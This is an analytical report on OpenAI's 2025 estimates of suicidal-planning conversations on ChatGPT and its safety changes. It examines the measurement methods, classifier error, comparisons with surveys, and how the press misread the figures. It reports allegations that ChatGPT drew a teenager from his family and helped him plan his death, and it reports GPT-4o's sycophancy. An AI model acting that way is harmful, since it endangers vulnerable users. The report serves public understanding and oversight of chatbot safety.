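# OpenAI's 2025 estimates of suicidal-planning conversations and the changes it made to ChatGPT

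## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 and what led to it

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI did not say how many people that was. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer applied the percentage to the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT every week and calculated a total of 1.2 million.

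OpenAI also estimated that, after it updated ChatGPT's default model at the start of October, answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its own standard 65% less often. The standard is a set of internal guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the answers the company does and does not want. An answer falls short if it does not fully comply, so the failures presumably include both dangerous answers and answers that only omit something the guides require.

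OpenAI itself measured how common suicidal-planning conversations were and how well its changes to ChatGPT worked. It used conversations that outsiders cannot see, and a family was suing it over their son's death at the time. The numbers may well be right, but they are easy to misread because they count different things and compare different models.

### Ideation, planning and intent

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Suicidal planning or intent is narrower and refers to signs that a person has worked out how to act on such thoughts or intends to act on them.

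The CDC's *Definitions*, a glossary from the US public-health agency, counts planning as part of suicidal ideation. *Suicidal Ideation*, a summary by the Indiana Youth Institute (IYI), notes that no definition is universally accepted and that studies are hard to compare because some definitions include planning while others treat it as a separate stage.

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical instrument, makes a finer division, which the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reproduces in its *Definition of Types of Suicidal Ideation and Behavior*. At the most severe level of ideation, the patient has an at least partly worked-out plan and some intent to carry it out. One level down, the patient has some intent but no specific plan. Both levels count as severe ideation, not as something beyond it. Researchers who tested the scale found that participants at these two levels had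 higher odds of attempting suicide during the study.

OpenAI's two estimates of how common such conversations are cover different sets of these categories. The 0.15% of users is an estimate of those whose conversations include explicit signs of planning or intent. The 0.05% of messages covers "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent", so it also includes hints and thoughts without a plan. OpenAI did not define planning, intent or ideation in its post, so a reader cannot tell whether its categories match those of the Columbia scale.

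People sometimes injure themselves without wanting to die. OpenAI's two prevalence figures cover only suicide, but most of its figures on answer quality combine suicide and self-harm.

### The models behind the comparisons

ChatGPT runs on models, the software that writes its answers, and OpenAI updates or replaces them every few months. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a system of several models. GPT-5 Instant answers quickly and handles ordinary chat. GPT-5 Thinking is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. A router sends each message to one of them.

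Two versions of GPT-5 Instant matter for the October figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a short supplement to GPT-5's safety document, dates them 15 August and 3 October. The August model is the baseline for most of the improvements OpenAI claimed. OpenAI trained the October model to detect signs of distress more accurately, de-escalate, and point people to crisis resources.

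GPT-4o is older than both. It is the model at issue in the lawsuit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. It also had a known tendency to agree with its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because its answers had become too agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

Comparing the October model with GPT-4o therefore covers changes over a longer period than comparing it with the August model. OpenAI had already said in August that GPT-5 gave non-ideal answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. If that is right, part of any gap between GPT-4o and the October model predates the October update.

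None of these models is the current default. OpenAI began rolling out a successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, on 12 November 2025, less than six weeks after the October model first reached users, according to *GPT‑5.1* (2025). OpenAI withdrew both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. By May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an OpenAI post about later safety changes.

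### From the lawsuit to the disclosure

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in the California Superior Court in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that spring at age 16. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Another family had already brought a similar suit against Character.AI, a rival chatbot maker, the previous autumn. The Raines' claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

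Adam's parents say he started using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as a confidant. They allege that it drew him away from his family and by April was helping him plan his death. They also make an allegation that bears directly on the October figures: OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, but the company never stopped the conversations. If they are right, OpenAI's systems detected the danger signs, but the company failed to respond adequately.

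OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, but the logs that would settle the point are under seal. More suits followed, and OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had brought several of them together in a single California proceeding. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three new suits.

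On the day the Raines filed suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but published sooner because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Much of the post describes safeguards that already existed. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers, automated systems that label messages or conversations, blocked answers that went against this training. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which a user was planning to hurt someone else. Citing privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

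In the post, OpenAI also admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a person first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. This is why the October disclosure includes a figure for long conversations. OpenAI also admits that its classifiers sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underrated its severity.

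On 2 September, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which set out its plans for the next 120 days. It would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It would also introduce parental controls within a month and give clinicians a larger part in the work. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* covered the plan alongside a series of press reports of deaths in differing circumstances. In one, a mother wrote about her 29-year-old daughter. ChatGPT had not encouraged the daughter to die, but it had not alerted anyone either, though a human therapist would have had to.

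Users noticed the first routing tests in late September, and some objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, published an explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reposted on 28 September (Willison (2025)). Turley said that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 in the middle of a chat when the conversation turned to sensitive and emotional topics. The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

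On 3 October OpenAI started to roll out the updated GPT-5 Instant and changed how ChatGPT routed sensitive conversations. OpenAI said the new version handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so sensitive messages to non-reasoning models would go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster.

OpenAI published the disclosure 24 days later, on 27 October. Along with the post and the addendum, it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Any evidence OpenAI had by then about the October model in real use came from less than four weeks of use.

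### The published figures

The table gives the figures on suicide and self-harm from both documents. The first six rows come from the post and the last three from the addendum. "Live traffic" means real conversations with users, and an automated grader is a language model that judges another model's answers. The not_unsafe score, from 0 to 1, is the share of answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows.

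| Figure | Unit | What it covers | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Share of weekly active users | Conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | None |
| 0.05% | Share of messages | Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | None |
| 65% fewer | Rate of answers that do not fully comply with the taxonomies | Live traffic (estimate) | August model |
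| 52% fewer | Undesired answers, as clinicians judged them (n = 630) | Challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide | GPT-4o |
| 91%, against 77% | Share of compliant answers, as an automated grader scored them | More than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide | "Previous GPT-5 model" (the August model) |
| Over 95% | "Reliability" | Long conversations that OpenAI chose because failure was likely | No earlier figure in the text |
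| 0.933, against 0.874 | not_unsafe score | Self-harm: intent | August model |
| 0.890, against 0.805 | not_unsafe score | Self-harm: instructions | August model |
| 0.994, against 0.994 | not_unsafe score | Self-harm: text combined with an image | August model |

These are different measurements with different baselines. The first two estimate how common the conversations are, not how well ChatGPT answers. The 65% improvement is in live answers compared with those of the August model, while the 52% improvement is in answers to hard cases compared with those of GPT-4o. The scores on hard cases are not everyday failure rates. OpenAI built those tests to be difficult and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic, so 91% compliance does not mean that 9% of ordinary users in crisis got a bad answer.

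OpenAI says it observed the 65% fall as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model". Its post gives no separate figure for either and does not attribute the whole fall to the October model.

For the other two conditions in the disclosure, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It noted that the categories overlap because one person or message can show more than one kind of risk.

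OpenAI called the prevalence figures an initial analysis and wrote that they "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and methods and as its users' behaviour changes. Because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how OpenAI measures them can change the result substantially. It also warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. A later figure below 0.15% could mean that fewer people are in danger, or only that OpenAI has changed what it counts.

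## How the weekly rates were measured

OpenAI published its two rates of suicidal conversation without describing how it measured them. Its post briefly explains why rare events are hard to measure and has a footnote about detection errors, and its addendum of the same day contains only test scores. Any estimate of this kind requires defining a category, detecting cases of it in conversations, counting the users or messages concerned, and dividing by a total. OpenAI did not describe most of its choices at each step, and several of them could change the 0.15% figure substantially.

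### From definition to percentage

For the user rate, OpenAI counts people whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The word "explicit" excludes people who only hint that they are in danger, but "potential" makes the category broader. A novelist, a nursing student or a person worried about a friend can write sentences that look like signs of planning, and OpenAI does not say whether it counts them. Its unpublished taxonomies presumably contain the rules for such cases. OpenAI says it reviews its definitions with outside experts in mental health and safety.

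Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, so nobody could have read all the conversations. In its footnote, OpenAI refers to "conversations flagged by our system", which suggests that a classifier identified them. It could be a language model with written instructions or a smaller program trained on labelled examples. Many classifiers give each conversation a score, and the people who run them choose the threshold above which a conversation counts as a case. The threshold OpenAI used is unknown. A lower threshold flags more real cases but also more false ones, so the same week of conversations can yield quite different rates.

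In August OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds of the classifier that blocks harmful content. It is unclear whether OpenAI also used that classifier, or a similar one, to measure the October rates.

The rates also depend on how much of a conversation the classifier reads. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be subtle or "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", and that a later chat may look harmless to a system that has no information about an earlier one. A classifier that reads messages one at a time would miss many such cases. This probably affects the user rate less than the message rate, because the user rate covers only explicit signs. But some explicit statements make sense only in context, such as a one-word answer to a direct question from ChatGPT.

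OpenAI does not say which languages its estimates cover. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of everyday use by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, that use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries. If the classifier misses more cases in languages other than English, the measured worldwide rate will fall as the mix of users changes, even if people are in as much danger as before. OpenAI also does not say whether clinicians or anyone else checked a sample of the flagged conversations.

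OpenAI probably ran the classifier on a sample of conversations, but it does not give a sample size or dates. It describes the data only as "current production traffic", meaning live conversations, so it is unclear whether the measurement came before or after the October model replaced the August one. The change of model could have affected the message rate in particular, because how much people write about suicide depends partly on how ChatGPT answers them.

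OpenAI did not give an error interval either. If it had classified a random sample of 10,000 users and found 15 cases, the textbook 95% interval would run from about 0.07% to 0.23%. With a million users and 1,500 cases, the interval would run from about 0.14% to 0.16%. OpenAI has more than enough data for the larger sample, so sampling error is probably a minor concern. Classifier mistakes are a bigger concern because they do not shrink as the sample grows.

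The last step is to divide by the number of weekly active users, which counts accounts rather than people. Chatterji and colleagues note that accounts somewhat outnumber people, since one person can have two. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in can also be counted twice after clearing cookies or switching devices. If a person talks about suicide from only one of two accounts, the other account lowers the measured rate.

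A worse distortion occurs if the numerator and denominator cover different people. Someone who deletes a conversation about suicide was still an active user that week. If OpenAI excludes deleted chats but includes the people who deleted them in its total number of users, the rate will be too low.

### What OpenAI's researchers disclosed about everyday use

OpenAI staff had described a similar measurement in detail six weeks earlier. To learn what people use ChatGPT for without reading anyone's messages, Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal information. A language model (GPT-5-mini for most tasks) then sorted each message into categories according to a written prompt, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The paper's appendix contains most of the prompts in full.

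They also left out deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of sharing their messages for model training, were not logged in, or had accounts that had been closed or banned. Each exclusion would matter for an estimate of suicide risk. OpenAI does not say whether it applied them to the October rates. If it did, the 0.15% leaves out minors who gave their real age (Adam Raine was 16) and conversations that people deleted because they were afraid someone would find them.

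To check the classifier, Chatterji and colleagues had annotators label messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a message concerned paid work, the classifier agreed with the annotators' majority verdict at 0.83, while the annotators agreed with one another at only 0.66. On whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer, the classifier's score was 0.14. Readers of the paper can therefore see that the first classification is trustworthy and the second is doubtful, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge the suicide classifier in this way.

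The annotators labelled 149 messages for the work question, which would be too few to check a suicide classifier. If such a classifier raised no false alarms on 149 harmless messages, its real false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 2%, more than ten times the 0.15% weekly rate that OpenAI reported. Validating a rate this low takes many thousands of labelled messages, or a way to concentrate the labelling where cases are likely.

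OpenAI may be withholding some details because a safety classifier's exact instructions could help people evade it, and because these conversations are among users' most private. Neither reason applies to the dates, the sample size, the languages or the measured error rates.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title that examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, criticises platform operators for releasing only summary statistics, which outsiders cannot re-analyse. This criticism also applies to Chatterji and colleagues' work, because readers can judge whether the method was sound but cannot rerun it on the ChatGPT messages.

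### People and messages

The share of messages, 0.05%, is a third of the share of users, 0.15%, even though it covers a broader set of signs, including hints and thoughts without a plan. The two figures are consistent because a single conversation is presumably enough to count a person in the user rate for the week, while most of that person's messages that week may be about homework or recipes. Those messages lower the message rate by adding to the total that OpenAI divides by.

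Platformer got its figure of 1.2 million people by applying the user rate to 800 million weekly users. The message rate applies to the total number of messages instead. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Their late-June count of 2.627 billion messages a day gives a similar weekly total of 18.4 billion. At a rate of 0.05%, about 9 million messages a week would contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

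The October number was probably higher. If 800 million users had each sent messages at the July rate, they would have sent about 20.6 billion a week, and about 10 million of those would have contained such signs. Chatterji and colleagues count only messages sent by users on consumer plans. OpenAI does not say whether its "messages" include ChatGPT's answers. If they do, the total would be about twice as large.

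With the July totals for both counts, dividing 9 million messages by 1.05 million users gives between eight and nine messages per person per week, compared with an average of about 26 messages on all subjects for each ChatGPT user. The result is at most an upper limit on the average, because some of the 9 million messages come from people who hinted at suicide or had thoughts without a plan, who are not counted among the 1.05 million users.

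People who write a lot count for more in the message rate. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 and left a log of nearly 1,800 pages from months of talking to the chatbot. A user with a log like hers can count only once a week in the user rate, but the message rate counts every message with a relevant sign.

The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning also depends on the length of the window. Over four weeks, it could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 0.6%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI doesn't say how many people recur, so its weekly rate is hard to compare with surveys that ask about a whole year. The user rates for suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance sum to 0.37%, but one person can appear in all three, so the share of users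 in at least one category is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

### How others misread and reused the rates

Platformer reported the user rates as shares of users, but heise online's *ChatGPT* reported that 0.15% of weekly conversations concerned suicide and self-harm. The article multiplied that percentage by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a number of users, each of whom may have had several such conversations.

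heise online also wrote that 0.05% of chats "even" contained concrete suicidal intentions, as if these were the gravest cases within the 0.15%. In fact the smaller percentage belongs to the looser category. Applying it to users produces another error: 0.05% of 800 million is 400,000, which is neither a number of people nor a number of messages.

The same article took OpenAI's claim of 65% to 80% fewer bad answers to mean that more than 20% of answers still fall short. A reduction of that size leaves 20% to 35% of the earlier failures. Their share of all answers depends on how often ChatGPT failed before, which OpenAI did not publish for live traffic.

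Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) wrongly describes the 0.07% as users with signs of "mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts". OpenAI's figure covers only psychosis and mania. The article later gives 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent alone, so if both descriptions were correct, more users would have suicidal plans or intent than suicidal thoughts.

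In August 2026, NPR applied OpenAI's rate to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people "expressing suicidal plans or intent" every week. NPR left out the word "potential", which was in the OpenAI wording it had quoted one sentence earlier. It presented the result as conditional on the number of users but not on the rate, which was almost ten months old. OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially, and it had since withdrawn GPT-5 Instant.

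Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's 0.15% rate in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* to estimate the yearly number of chatbot conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found no source with a complete count, so they first estimated how many Americans use any chatbot in a week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the proportion of its users who live in the United States. That weekly figure rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% to each week and added up the weeks, which gave roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

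They acknowledge that one user may have several such conversations and that a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once. They also assume that people behave alike on all the main chatbots. OpenAI's definition covers explicit planning, which is narrower than the category they want, and this by itself probably makes their totals too low. They apply OpenAI's October 2025 rate to all 24 months, so the threefold rise comes entirely from growth in the number of chatbot users and doesn't reflect any change in how common such conversations were per user.

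Mengesha and colleagues also ran an automated search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. They used it to estimate how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. The estimate was two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of which relied on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation, which does not measure how often ChatGPT responded badly. The researchers call such lower-bound figures unrepresentative and do not use them as their main estimate.

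### False alarms and missed cases

All these calculations assume the 0.15% is accurate, but OpenAI says in its footnote that it faces a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged cases that really belong to the category, and recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," it writes, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

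Suppose 100 people in a population of one million have a disease. A test with 99% recall finds 99 of them. If the test also has 99% specificity, it correctly clears 99% of the 999,900 healthy people and wrongly flags the remaining 1%, or 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 people who test positive, fewer than one in a hundred are sick. The test is no worse than it would be for a common disease, but it produces more false positives because far more of the people tested are healthy.

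OpenAI does not mention specificity in the footnote, though it matters most for a rare category. By OpenAI's estimate, suicidal planning is 15 times as common as the disease in its example, but 9,985 of every 10,000 users are still outside the category. Wrongly flagging just 0.15% of them would produce about as many false positives as there are real cases.

If recall and specificity are known, the observed rate can be corrected. Flagged users come from two groups: people in the category whom the classifier catches, and people outside it whom the classifier flags by mistake. So:

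observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The table shows the correction applied to an observed rate of 0.15%. The recall and specificity values are illustrative because OpenAI has published none.

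| Recall | Specificity | True rate | Users, out of 800 million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | About 0.06% | About 500,000 | 33% |
| 50% | 99.99% | About 0.28% | About 2.2 million | 93% |
| Any | 99.85% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Out of every 10,000 users, the classifier flags 15. In the first row, the specificity is 99.9%, so about 10 of those are false alarms. The other five are real, and since the classifier finds only 80% of real cases, there must be about six in all. In the second row, only one of the 15 is a false alarm, but the classifier misses half of the real cases, so the 14 it finds imply a total of 28. In the third row, all 15 are false alarms.

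That last case cannot be true, because some people do tell ChatGPT that they plan to end their lives. So if 0.15% is the raw share of users whom the classifier flagged, its specificity must be higher than 99.85%. An increase in specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly matter for a common condition, but here it can more than quadruple the estimate if recall also falls.

The true rate can also be calculated as the observed rate times precision, divided by recall. When precision and recall are equal, false positives and missed cases cancel out, so even a fairly poor classifier gives the right total. When precision is lower than recall, the observed rate is too high. OpenAI acknowledges false positives and calls the detection of these conversations an ongoing area of research, but it does not say whether false positives outnumber missed cases. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading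 flagged conversations. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed cases are scattered among the 99.85% of users whom the classifier did not flag.

All of this assumes the 0.15% is a raw rate, but OpenAI does not say whether it is. It calls its prevalence figures "our current best estimates", which could mean it has already corrected them for known errors. If so, applying the formula would correct for the same errors twice.

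The formula also needs a specificity measured per user, but the classifier may work on messages or whole conversations. OpenAI defines precision in terms of conversations but reports its rates per user and per message. The false-alarm rate per user can be much higher than the rate per message, because each message a user sends is another chance for an error. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a user sends 26 messages in a week, roughly the average, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.26%, assuming the errors are independent. That is more than the 0.15% of users that OpenAI reported. Real errors tend to cluster in the same people, such as someone writing a crime novel, so the true figure would be lower. But heavy users would still be more likely than light users to be counted in the 0.15% by mistake.

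A change in the classifier could also look like a change in the users. In the first row of the table, the true rate is about 0.06%. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.85% while recall stayed at 80%, the observed rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.20%, an increase of a third, even though the true rate had not changed. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can still be sound if the measurement stays consistent, however inaccurate it is. OpenAI's rates do not yet provide a trend to test. When OpenAI described its next round of safety changes in May 2026, it reported new test results but no new weekly rate.

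## What the 0.15% figure can be compared with

Surveys of the general population produce much higher percentages than OpenAI's 0.15%. In the United States, about 5% of adults (12.8 million) seriously considered suicide in 2023, and 1.4% (3.7 million) made a plan, according to the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health. In the World Health Organization's World Mental Health Surveys, which covered more than 100,000 adults in 21 countries during the 2000s, about 2% reported suicidal thoughts in the past year and 0.6% to 0.7% reported a plan.

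OpenAI's user rate covers only signs of planning or intent, so the rates for suicide plans are the closer match. But the gap between 1.4% and 0.15% does not mean that ChatGPT's users are at lower risk than other people, or that nine in ten of those in danger hide it from the chatbot.

### A week against a year

These survey rates cover 12 months, whereas OpenAI's covers one week. Someone who made a plan in March still counts in a survey that November, but counts in OpenAI's rate only in the weeks when they write about it to ChatGPT.

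If 1.4% of ChatGPT's users made a suicide plan each year, the same rate as American adults, and each wrote about it in only one week, the weekly rate would be about 0.03%. To reach 0.15%, each of them would have to show signs of planning in five or six different weeks on average, or about 12 at the international rate. So the 0.15% figure may be high, even though it is lower than the annual rates in surveys. ChatGPT's users may be at greater risk than average, or their crises may last for months. OpenAI's category is also wider than a survey question about plans, since it includes intent without a plan and signs that are only "potential", and some of the flagged cases are false alarms. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

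Converting the weekly rate into a yearly one doesn't give a useful comparison either. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people recur every week, to 7.8%, if nobody recurs. That range includes the American figures for both suicide plans and serious thoughts of suicide.

### Who uses ChatGPT and who confides in it

ChatGPT's users are not representative of any country's population. Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly half of the messages from adults came from users under 26, and in the American survey young adults report suicidal thoughts more often than older adults. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of only about 18% for the share of users who live in the United States, so an American survey is a poor benchmark for users elsewhere.

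Interviewers also ask everyone in their sample the question, while a ChatGPT user usually has to raise the subject. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. The researchers added questions about chatbots and anonymous online sources to a standard help-seeking questionnaire. Participants were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals such as therapists and general practitioners.

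Their willingness to use a chatbot did not correlate with their willingness to use either of those groups, but it did correlate with their willingness to use anonymous online sources. After adjustment for people's general inclination to seek help, those more likely to turn to a chatbot were less likely to turn to friends. Some people may therefore turn to a chatbot but not to friends. With 58 participants, this is only a hint, and Heo and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also measured intentions rather than conversations, so the share of people in crisis who tell a chatbot is still missing.

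For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts and then surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most were already in treatment. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people, rather than that they could not get treatment.

Participants with more severe conditions were also less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis. If people in acute danger expect a referral they do not want, some may avoid saying outright that they have a plan. A count of explicit signs would then miss them. Varadarajan and colleagues did not test this. Their survey cannot show how common it is to use AI for support, because they recruited only people who had done so.

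### Mental health in public chat logs

Some outside researchers have measured conversations directly, though not OpenAI's private ones. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, analysed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Chatterji and colleagues used to check their classifier. McBain and Zhang's team wanted to know why estimates of mental health use differ so much. Their examples include OpenAI's figure of 0.01% for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers have used AI chatbots as "companions".

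A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four aspects: how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe the distress was. The researchers then counted conversations under two definitions. The narrow definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The broad definition covered any conversation in which mental health came up, even marginally, and 30,394 (4.90%) met it, about 23 times as many.

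The 0.21% is close to OpenAI's 0.15% only by coincidence and doesn't independently support it. OpenAI counted users, whereas McBain and colleagues counted conversations. Their narrow category also covers more than suicide, including a person asking for help with panic attacks. They scored the severity of distress but published no rate for suicidal thoughts or plans. WildChat's users had also agreed to make their conversations public, which someone planning suicide may be reluctant to do. The abstract describes the work as a study of adolescents, but the methods section mentions no selection by age.

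The broad estimate of 4.90% is also uncertain because the classifier makes errors. Two human reviewers coded 370 conversations, a third settled the 22 on which they disagreed, and the researchers compared the classifier's labels with the final codes. The classifier's specificity was 95%, so it wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that were not about mental health, which is about as large as the entire broad estimate. The error rates may not apply to the full collection because, judging by these rates, about a tenth of the test conversations concerned mental health, twice the share the classifier found overall.

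McBain and colleagues recommend that companies and researchers report separate rates for crisis conversations, clinically framed conversations and wider emotional conversations. OpenAI's 0.15% belongs in the first category, while much larger survey figures usually describe the third. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, told respondents that "mental health concerns" ranged from personal difficulties to mental health conditions. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. That figure is compatible with OpenAI's 0.15% because it covers a wider category of use.

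### Extending the rate to other chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming more or less dangerous for Americans who raise suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used the 0.15% figure to estimate that there were roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated how many of those conversations involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them.

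The researchers used OpenAI's published results on answer quality to estimate the share of undesired answers at about 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, and 8% from October. They applied these shares month by month and estimated 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad conversations grew about 1.7-fold while all conversations of this kind tripled, so the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The researchers call this pattern "Mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm.

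That conclusion depends little on the 0.15% figure, which multiplies both the bad conversations and the total and so cancels out when one is divided by the other. The label would be the same if the true rate were 0.05% or 0.5%, though the counts in the millions would change.

The label depends mainly on the failure rates, which come from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests, so 60% is probably far too high for ordinary conversations. The downward trend could still be real if everyday answers improved in proportion, but the test results alone do not establish that.

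The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots failed as often as ChatGPT in the same months, although each company updates its models on its own schedule. This assumption covered more of the market over time, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. As of May 2026, there was no published rate of such conversations for Google's Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and may attract quite different conversations.

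Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and rate their confidence as medium. Their statistical model gives "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. These weights depend on rough margins of error that they chose themselves, a factor of 2 for the bad conversations and 1.5 for the total.

### What the rate can show about causes

OpenAI's figure supports the claim that people in crisis talk to ChatGPT. Even if most of the flagged users were false positives, hundreds of thousands of real cases a week could remain, and families have found such conversations in chat logs.

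No prevalence rate can show whether ChatGPT causes crises. A person may turn to the chatbot because they are already suicidal, or may become more suicidal through using it, and the count would include them either way. OpenAI notes that emotional distress is present in every society, so some conversations on a growing service will involve it. This is plausible, but the 0.15% figure does not show that ChatGPT only reflects existing distress. Even if ChatGPT users had the same rate of suicidal planning as everyone else, the chatbot could be helping some of them and harming others.

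Evidence on causes would have to come from following people over time and comparing chatbot users with similar non-users, or from detailed records of individual cases. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more AI behaviour that facilitated harm, and more reliance on AI, than other participants. This finding warrants further study, but it relies on self-reports, and participants with suicidal thoughts may simply have had more conversations in which a harmful answer was possible.

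### Whether the rate is rising or falling

Showing a trend requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and there seem to be two for the broader practice of seeking mental health advice from chatbots. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports survey estimates that 13.1% of American adolescents and young adults had done so in 2024 and 19.2%, about 8.2 million people, in 2025. If comparable samples were asked the same question in both years, the increase is good evidence that more young people use chatbots in this way, but it is not evidence that more of them are suicidal.

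OpenAI does not appear to have published a second weekly rate of suicidal planning, even in its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, released on 7 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI reported that less than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours without a break. Teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared.

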